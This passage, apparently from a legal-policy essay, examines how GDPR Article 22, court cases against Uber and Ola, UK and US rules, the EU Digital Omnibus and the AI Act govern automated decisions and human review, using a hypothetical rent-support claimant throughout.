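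The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), turned the ruling's general terms into more practical advice in draft guidelines of April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. The organisation gives a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision, covering the types of data used and their overall weight. On request, it also gives a personal explanation covering the data and weights used in that case and any intermediate scores. The AP advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave the reader unsure what happened. An organisation that withholds information must say so and explain why. The draft guidelines apply only to fully automated decisions.

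### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The automation was not in doubt in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet. But when drivers brought a challenge in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing company Uber, it argued that its staff had made the decisions.

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. Nobody at the company spoke to them first, and they lost their income from the platform. The drivers asked how the decisions had been made. Their right to learn the logic involved depended on whether the decisions were solely automated under Article 22, so the courts had to look closely at what Uber's staff did.

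Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud and a specialised risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*, an article by the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

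The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary from a database of labour cases, reports that the judges found Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The company could not point to a case in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and block and then decided on the basis of that conversation. The district court had relied on a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that people used it to reach decisions, and two signatures were not enough to show this.

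The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber had wrongly refused information to the first, second and fourth drivers, but that the third had not shown enough. The result therefore depends on the evidence in each case, and a company using the same procedure can pass the test for one driver and fail it for another.

The court ruled on two related cases the same day. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings. In the other, British drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile it kept of each driver. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* lists the automated decisions the court recognised, which include assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts.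 According to WageIndicator, Ola had to give its drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Uber had also claimed trade secrecy, but it had not justified withholding the information entirely.

The drivers won their case but did not immediately get their answers. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied fully and held it liable for €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

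In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers automatically and telling them too little about it. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta over data transfers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it covered Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022.

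Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The AP found no human intervention in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which cooperated in the case. The AP treated even a temporary suspension as significant because a blocked driver cannot earn from the platform. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told reporters these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

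Uber is appealing. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. If the courts accept the regulator's facts, the fine will confirm that a suspension can fall under Article 22 even if the company calls it temporary. It will be less useful as a guide to weak human review, because on those facts there was no human review.

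A further lawsuit would extend Article 22 to routine decisions about a driver's work. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of its Dutch class action, the foundation Stichting WIE International claims that Uber breaks the ban whenever its software sets a fare or allocates a ride. A single fare of a few euros can hardly affect a driver significantly, so the claim depends largely on whether courts consider the combined effect of many such decisions. The foundation's economists made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

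### The official who clicks "confirm"

Suppose Daniel is on leave, and a colleague, Eva, handles Nadia's application for help with the rent. Eva's screen shows Nadia's name, the score of 65 and the words "high risk, refuse". She doesn't have the payslips in front of her, and she has 200 files to finish that day. She clicks "confirm" after eight seconds, and the city sends a refusal letter with Eva's name at the bottom.

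The letter is clearly a decision. If a contractor had supplied the score and the city almost always followed it, SCHUFA suggests that the score would be a decision too. Whether the score is itself a decision matters less when the city runs the software, because the city then both produces the score and issues the refusal, and Nadia can ask it her questions.

The refusal is very probably a solely automated decision, although the city will argue that Eva made it. She had a second button, marked "reject", and may have had formal authority to press it, but she lacked the time and information to form her own view, so her involvement was hardly meaningful. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, the city would have to show what its reviewers really do. If its log showed that they had confirmed 630 of 640 flags, that alone would not prove that nobody looked, since reviewers would also agree nearly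 every time with a very accurate score. But 490 of the 640 people flagged are honest, so officials who had checked would have rejected most of the flags.

Its effect is also serious enough, because the refusal denies Nadia a public benefit and the money she needs to keep her flat.

The city then needs an exception. It has no contract with Nadia, and a box she ticked on the application form does not amount to free consent, so it must rely on a law that authorises the decision. If the city cites a statute that lets it "use data analysis to detect fraud", this may allow it to search for suspicious claims, but it is a weak basis for refusing them automatically. Unless the statute also contains safeguards, it fails the test that the CJEU set in SCHUFA. Even a better statute would leave the difficulty that rent support depends on things like income, rent and household size, not on whether a claimant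 resembles people whom investigators caught in earlier years.

On these facts, the city has broken Article 22. Nadia can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and she can claim compensation for any damage she has suffered. She can also demand the explanation described above and use it in an ordinary appeal against the refusal.

### A real review of a bad score

In another version of the case, the software is the same, but Eva has twenty minutes for the file, access to the payslips, training, and a manager who accepts overrides. She reads everything. The varying pay looks odd to her, the 65 makes her more suspicious, and she refuses the claim.

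Eva has made a mistake, but her involvement was meaningful, so Article 22 probably no longer applies. The city then needs no law authorising automated decisions, and Nadia loses the article's rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Her claim to an explanation of the software's logic becomes uncertain, because the CJEU derived that right from the rules on automated decisions. She keeps her other GDPR rights, including access to her data, and any appeal that national law allows. In an appeal, however, the city will defend Eva's reasoning, and the model that influenced her may never come up.

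Article 22 does not apply to a score that a person reviews properly, even if the model is wrong about three in four of the people it flags. The GDPR's general duties of fairness and accuracy still apply, but they are much less specific than the safeguards that an authorising law must contain. An agency can therefore avoid the stricter rules by employing better reviewers while keeping a poor model, even though the model still influences the reviewers' judgment.

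SCHUFA may close part of this gap. The Court asked how heavily the lender relied on the score and did not examine whether a bank employee had read the file. Arguably, then, a score remains a decision even when officials review it conscientiously, if they almost always follow it. The opposing argument is that "solely" would then mean very little, and that the ruling was meant for cases involving separate organisations, where the organisation explaining the refusal has never seen the scoring formula. The judgment gives some support to both readings.

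Levitina raises a more practical problem, which is that an organisation judges for itself, at least at first, whether its human involvement is meaningful. If it decides that it is, it may also decide that it need not tell anyone that software took part, and the people affected then have no reason to ask. Uber's drivers at least knew that something had gone wrong, because their accounts had stopped working, whereas Nadia has only a letter signed by an official. Levitina would require organisations to tell people in every case that software took part and how much of the decision was left to a person.

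## The case for letting machines decide, with a human available on request

Under Article 22, automated decisions are an exception that needs justification. Some governments, economists and lawyers would make them the normal way to handle routine cases, with a person available to anyone who objects. They judge a procedure by its speed, its accuracy and whether it treats similar people alike. They expect software to do better than officials on all three when the task is narrow and past results are plentiful.

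### Time, money and consistency

Delay does harm even when the decision is correct. Suppose Nadia needs help with this month's rent. A decision that arrives in six weeks may come after she has lost her flat, while software could approve her claim in seconds.

Compulsory review also uses staff time on cases that nobody disputes. If officials in Nadia's city spend ten minutes on each of the year's 10,000 claims, they use about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job, and ten minutes is too short to telephone a warehouse. If the software instead decided every claim and 300 people contested the result, the same hours would allow more than five hours for each contested claim. On this view, requiring a person to review every file leaves officials too little time on each one to help anyone.

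One argument for automated decisions is that they are more consistent than those of officials and other professionals, who can judge the same case very differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, described an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Software gives the same answer to the same facts every time. This is a benefit only when the answer is right, and Robodebt wrongly assigned debts to people by averaging their income. But a consistent error is at least easier to correct for everyone at once.

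### What the bail study found

Accuracy matters more than speed or consistency, because few people would accept a fast and consistent procedure that made more mistakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential attempt to measure the difference in accuracy between people and machines. It examined the decisions New York City judges make soon after an arrest about whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. These decisions were unusually suitable for a test because they depended on that single prediction.

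The researchers had records of 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released just under three quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on some of the cases to predict who would miss a court date, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and tested it on other cases. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

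The team next simulated a rule that ranks defendants by predicted risk and jails those at the top. With the same number of people in jail, the rule would have reduced what the paper calls crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime. The researchers also found a city could make such gains while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

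These figures are uncertain because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed their court dates if released. The judge may also have had good reasons for jailing them that are not in the records. Two 22-year-old men with identical records are the same in the model, but the judge may see that one has come with his parents and an employer, and release only him. Assuming that the jailed man would have behaved as well as the released one would then make the judge look too harsh.

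Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this by using the differences between judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and a strict judge releases 80. Because the outcomes of all 90 are on record, the researchers can have the model hypothetically jail the ten riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The model did better, because many of the extra people whom strict judges jailed were low risks.

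This test shows that a model could choose better whom to jail among the people lenient judges release, but it provides no evidence about people whom even those judges kept in jail. Both headline simulations release some of those people. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would behave much like released defendants with similar records, and then check how much the gains shrank if the jailed defendants were riskier. Gains remained even under quite pessimistic assumptions, but the 24.7% and 41.9% figures are still estimates of what would have happened.

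Another result supports the argument from consistency. The researchers built a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, and a rule based on its predictions also outperformed the judges. Such a rule follows the judges' habits but leaves out their day-to-day variation, much of which apparently made their decisions worse. If that variation had mostly reflected useful things the judges saw in court, removing it should have done harm.

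The study compares a model with unaided judges on a task that suits models. It doesn't show that a welfare agency's fraud score is any good. A benefits office also has the problem of unseen outcomes. If Nadia's agency refused everyone who scored 60 or more and investigated none of them, its files would list them all as suspected cheats, including the honest ones. It would learn of its errors only from the people who complained.

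### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since moved its own version towards this view. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, an organisation needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to take a significant decision by machine alone. It may now do so on almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it applies the safeguards.

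Article 22A makes meaningful human involvement a statutory test, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling. The test for what counts as a significant decision is unchanged.

Article 22B keeps the older restriction for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. A significant decision that uses such data, even in part, may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the use of the data serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that lets organisations use data for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without first weighing the effect on the person.

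Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions concerning them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations on several of these points, including which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Ministers could use that power to rule out Eva's eight-second click, or to accept involvement that is only slightly better.

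The ICO began consulting in March 2026 on draft guidance to the new articles. The draft keeps the established idea that a reviewer must take an active part and be able to change the outcome. This definition now matters less, though, because a British council that called Eva's click a review would be avoiding only the safeguards, rather than a ban as under the old rule. It could lawfully have let the software refuse the claim.

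If Nadia lived in Leeds, the council could refuse her automatically based on her earnings and addresses, provided it had a legal ground such as carrying out its public duties. It would have to tell her and offer her a person to talk to. If the model also used her medical certificates, the council would have to meet the stricter conditions. The Act leaves other law in place, including the duty of public bodies to decide rationally and the ban on discrimination, so the council could still lose in court over a bad model.

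### Appeals in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists decisions on federal benefits among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

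Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

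M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration that told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. The 2025 memorandum kept the appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's unemployment office.

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on AI in consequential decisions. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It required an organisation that used AI to reach an adverse decision to explain its reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February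 to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. The new act drops the general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination but keeps notices, explanations of adverse results, correction of data and an opportunity for human review.

In one way, Colorado's approach protects people better than Article 22. Both versions of the law cover software that contributes substantially to a decision, even if a person makes it. Article 22 probably doesn't apply if Eva reads Nadia's file properly before refusing the claim. Under a law like Colorado's, Nadia would still get an explanation and a review, because the score influenced the result.

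### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The draft replaced the statement of a person's right at the start of Article 22 with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations the article already allows.

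Read literally, the old and new wordings permit the same decisions. The rewording could still matter, because European courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and the CJEU based its "prohibition in principle" on the existing text.

The Commission made a more practical change to the contract exception, which would be available whether or not a person could have made the decision. An online lender, for example, might decide on €500 loans in seconds, while an employee could not decide until the next morning. If "necessary" means that only a machine could make the decision, the lender can hardly ever use the exception, because a person could nearly always make it instead.

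Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the amendment to Article 22 from their first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi (2026) welcomed that text's deletions for preserving key safeguards, but warned that other changes could still weaken the GDPR. Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that by May the Council was amending the article again, but with the person's right restored. The Council had also moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how an EU law is interpreted but doesn't directly bind anyone.

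The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) contains the resulting compromise. Article 22 again gives people "the right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, with the same exceptions. Recital 38 adds that an organisation relying on a contract may automate a decision that a human could also take, but should use the least intrusive method if several would work equally well. The lender would therefore get most of what the Commission had offered, but less securely, because the permission is in a recital rather than in the article.

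Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's version, regards this as a loss. He calls the contract point that version's most useful clarification, and expects data protection authorities to read a recital as narrowly as they have read the rest of the GDPR. He also complains that the compromise has the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, specify criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. That complaint is weaker, since the board has had this task under the GDPR from the start and the June draft only updates the cross-reference.

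The governments settled their position only on 21 October 2026, when they adopted document ST 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The arguments that drew attention were about cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers all three but does not list automated decisions among the main changes.

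Parliament has not adopted a position yet. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees appeared on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties committee draft. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate. Article 22 stays in force unchanged until they finish.

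None of this would help Nadia's city much, because it cannot use the contract exception. The likely beneficiaries are companies that lend, insure or sell subscriptions.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The laws described so far fix the amount of human review in advance. Utah is trying to reduce review as a system builds up a record. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's stages.

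| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the doctor can still correct it, though perhaps after the patient has begun to use the cream. After that, no doctor sees most patients' cases, and their protection depends on doctors finding a fault in the sample they review before it reaches many people.

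If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A fault that harms one patient in 2,000 would probably go undetected through both stages. These calculations assume that the physician notices every mistake.

Utah has limited the harm an error can do by choosing a mild condition and allowing only a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so 500 cases is a defensible amount of evidence. A benefits agency could copy the method, with officials approving the first few hundred refusals and checking samples later, but an error does more harm when a family may lose its home. Nolla's patients also chose to use the service and can see a doctor if the cream doesn't work, whereas Nadia has only one welfare office.

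### Who asks for a review

A right to human review on request protects people only if they use it. To use it, they must know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and confidence to object. Critics think that few people meet all these conditions, and that those who most need the money at stake are the least likely to.

Nobody publishes comprehensive figures on how often people contest solely automated decisions. The nearest large body of evidence comes from American health insurance, where insurers refuse millions of claims a year, using a mixture of software and staff, and must report how many patients appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals by insurers on the federal marketplace. Insurers overturned 44% of the refusals that patients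 appealed.

KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use, are higher. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2023, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that four in five of all the refusals were mistaken. But some of the refusals that nobody appealed were very likely mistaken too.

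At these rates, review on request would correct few of the errors in Nadia's city. The software there flags 490 honest claimants. If it refused them all and 1% objected, about five would get a review. At the Medicare Advantage rate, 57 would, and even if all of them won, 433 honest people would go without their money. The reviewer imagined earlier, who checked every flag and cleared 60% of the honest claimants, corrected 294 errors.

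Supporters can answer that the comparison depends on a very poor model, and that no one should automate refusals with software that is wrong three times in four. They can also point out that appeal rates depend partly on how people are notified. A letter that states plainly that a computer made the decision, lists the facts it used and gives a telephone number will produce more objections than a notice in an online account that the claimant has stopped using, which was how Michigan's agency contacted many people. An agency could also have staff telephone everyone whom the software proposes to refuse, but staff would then be reviewing every refusal again.

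This model therefore depends heavily on the rules on notice. Britain's Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about significant automated decisions, whereas the American federal memorandum no longer does. EU negotiators have so far protected the notice requirements. The Digital Omnibus would excuse some small organisations from telling people how their data is used, but the June draft withholds that exemption from anyone who takes automated decisions under Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* notes that the Council also ruled out the exemption in employment and in dealings with public authorities.

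People who suspect that software was involved can ask for their data, as Uber's drivers did, and the Omnibus also affects this right. The Commission wanted organisations to be able to refuse requests that abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An agency might have tried to refuse Nadia's request on that ground if she had wanted her file to fight the refusal of her rent support. An official opinion on the package, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, recommended looking for an abusive intention instead, and the June draft does so. A request made to prepare an appeal should easily pass that test.

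Low appeal rates also limit what an agency can learn about its own software. If only five of the 490 honest people complain, managers see five errors in 10,000 claims and can reasonably think the model works well. Researchers could estimate the errors of the judges in the bail study because the judges differed from one another. An agency that applies a single threshold to everyone has no such variation to study unless it sends some files to an official whether or not anyone has asked for a review.

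## The case for building human oversight into the system: the EU AI Act

Whether officials review every claim or only the contested ones, they depend on their software. If Daniel's screen shows only "65, high risk", he can't tell which facts produced the score or how often such scores are wrong. Training and extra time would not give him that information. The AI Act rests on the view that a reviewer can help only if the system's makers designed it so that people can understand, question and stop it, and that the law therefore has to bind the maker as well as the user.

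Under the Act, the provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If a contractor built Nadia's fraud model, the contractor is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that built its own model would be both. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) trace the emphasis on providers to European product safety law in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The maker of a circular saw has to fit a guard however careful the buyer's staff are, and the Act treats oversight similarly.

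### Which public uses are high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems. The European Commission estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Some are safety parts of products such as lifts. The others have uses that appear on a list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers much of what public bodies do.

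| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public benefits and services | Judging who is eligible; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming a benefit; ranking emergency calls |
| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk that someone will offend |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to decide visa and asylum applications |
| Justice | Helping a judge research and interpret facts and law |
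| Education | Deciding admissions; marking; detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | Sorting job applications; deciding promotions and dismissals |
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |

The wording on benefits, which the civil liberties group Statewatch quotes in its *Annex I*, has no exception for fraud detection, although the next item, on credit scoring, does. The European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services* also includes checks on whether people who already receive a benefit are entitled to it. A fraud score that leads the city to refuse Nadia's claim is therefore high-risk.

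If the score only selected claimants for a home visit, the contractor might argue that the score did not judge anyone's eligibility. The European Commission excludes software that merely directs an application to the right official because such software, unlike a fraud score, does not evaluate the applicant.

The Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people, so probably none of these duties would have applied to Robodebt's averaging.

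### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm because its task is minor. Such a system may perform a narrow procedure, such as turning scanned payslips into a table, or improve finished human work, such as the wording of a letter. It may prepare material for an assessment, for example by translating a foreign tenancy agreement. It may also detect unusual patterns in past decisions, as long as it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

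This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. It is meant for systems that leave the real evaluation of the person to a later or separate step, and a profile is already an evaluation. The contractor therefore cannot call Nadia's score preparatory just because Daniel makes the decision.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider a serious gap. If an official approves a claim, the software marks her approval as unusual, and she changes her mind, it would be hard to show whether the mark or the file persuaded her. The profiling rule limits the damage because it covers tools that score people, but tools that assess documents or officials' decisions can still qualify.

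The Commission's draft guidelines would narrow the gap a little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that they keep a system in the high-risk class if the human reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. A provider that claims the exemption must also record its reasons before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build a safeguard into the software, specify one for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Nadia's contractor might make the software hold back every refusal until an official has opened the payslips, and tell the city how many files one official can properly check in a day.

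The text published by the European Commission lists five things that the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers need to understand what the system does well and badly so that they can monitor it and notice faults. In Nadia's city, the most important limit is that most of the people the system flags are honest. Daniel would also need to know if the model did especially badly with shift workers.

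**Awareness of automation bias.** The article singles out systems that give recommendations to a human decision-maker as a particular concern. The contractor could show Daniel the payslips first and the score only after he has noted his own view. The order might matter because, as Baum and Laux explain, a person's value as a check often depends on whether they form a judgment independently of the machine or through it, and two officials with the same role can differ in this.

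The screen could state that roughly one flagged claimant in four is cheating, so that officials interpret the output correctly and don't read Nadia's score of 65 as a 65% chance of fraud.

**Disregard or override the output.** An overseer must be free to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to reverse its result. Daniel's "reject" button has to stop the refusal letter. If the button worked only with a supervisor's code that nobody ever issued, he could not override the output.

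A stop button or similar procedure must bring the AI system to a halt "in a safe state". This is easier to picture for a machine tool than for a benefits office, where a sudden halt could leave hundreds of families unable to pay their rent. A safe state there might mean that existing payments continue and staff take over new claims.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer missed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. But a blurred photograph may mislead both, so the real gain is probably smaller. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate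 in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### One benefits system, from contractor to claimant

Before selling the fraud model, the contractor has to manage its risks, check the data, write technical documentation and instructions, make the system keep logs, and test its accuracy. Nadia's model learned from past investigations, so the contractor would have to examine whether the investigators' choices had skewed it. The contractor then certifies its own work. Of the uses on the list, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

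The contractor may lack information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, using the example of a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's maker is responsible for compliance, but the model's supplier may keep the relevant details secret. Recruiters then struggle to oversee the tool because its maker cannot fully explain it. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information they will provide, and amendments in 2026 made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

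Before the city first uses the system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover: how, when and how often the city will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Private bodies that provide public services have the same duty, as do companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

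Nadia's score rises with changes of address and irregular pay, so the assessment ought to name people in insecure housing and shift workers as groups at risk. The city must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but Article 27 does not make it wait for approval. A city could therefore describe the danger to shift workers accurately and go ahead anyway, though the assessment could then help a claimant's lawyer.

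Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets the city's main duties once the system is running. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eva, who had 200 files and no payslips, had little support. The city must also ensure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

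If the city has reason to think the system endangers people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the contractor and the authority and suspend use of the system. Under a similar duty, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt's averaging would have been a reason to stop using it.

Nadia should also be told about the software, because Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This requirement covers part of the general duty that Levitina proposed.

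After the refusal, Article 86 gives Nadia a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* covers decisions made "on the basis of the output", so the right applies whether or not an official read the file. Nadia would therefore be entitled to an explanation even after Eva's careful review, when it is doubtful that the GDPR gives Nadia that right.

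The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must equip people to challenge the decision. In a more sceptical analysis, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expects the Act's right to explanation to have a limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will matter most for decisions that a person has genuinely reviewed.

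If the contractor fails to meet its duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so the city may face no fine. Nadia can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not give her a right to have her claim decided again.

### When the duties start

Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14, 26 and 27, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission wanted to tie the start date to the standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

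Older systems have longer, and some may never have to comply.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New design, first marketed or used from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older design that changes significantly after that date | From the change |
| Older design for public authorities, unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older design for private companies, unchanged | No fixed date |

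The deadline depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market or entered use. If the contractor supplies one city in November 2027, it can sell the same design to fifty more in 2029, and all of them will have until August 2030 to comply. If such a system helps to refuse someone in January 2028, Article 14 might not apply to the system for more than two and a half years. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change in design, and a contractor that retrains its model every year on new claims will presumably say that the design is the same.

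The postponement does not cover Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The right it grants may still be hard to use, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A city could argue that nobody can rely on the right until then.

The missing standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. They were still overdue when the legislators adopted the amendments in July 2026. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission consulted on its draft classification guidelines until 23 June 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, paying particular attention to the needs of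 local public authorities. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already written its own *Human oversight guideline*.

The same amendments relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Employers now only have to support their staff's learning, not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change the stricter requirement in Article 26 that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training.

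### Proving that a reviewer was aware

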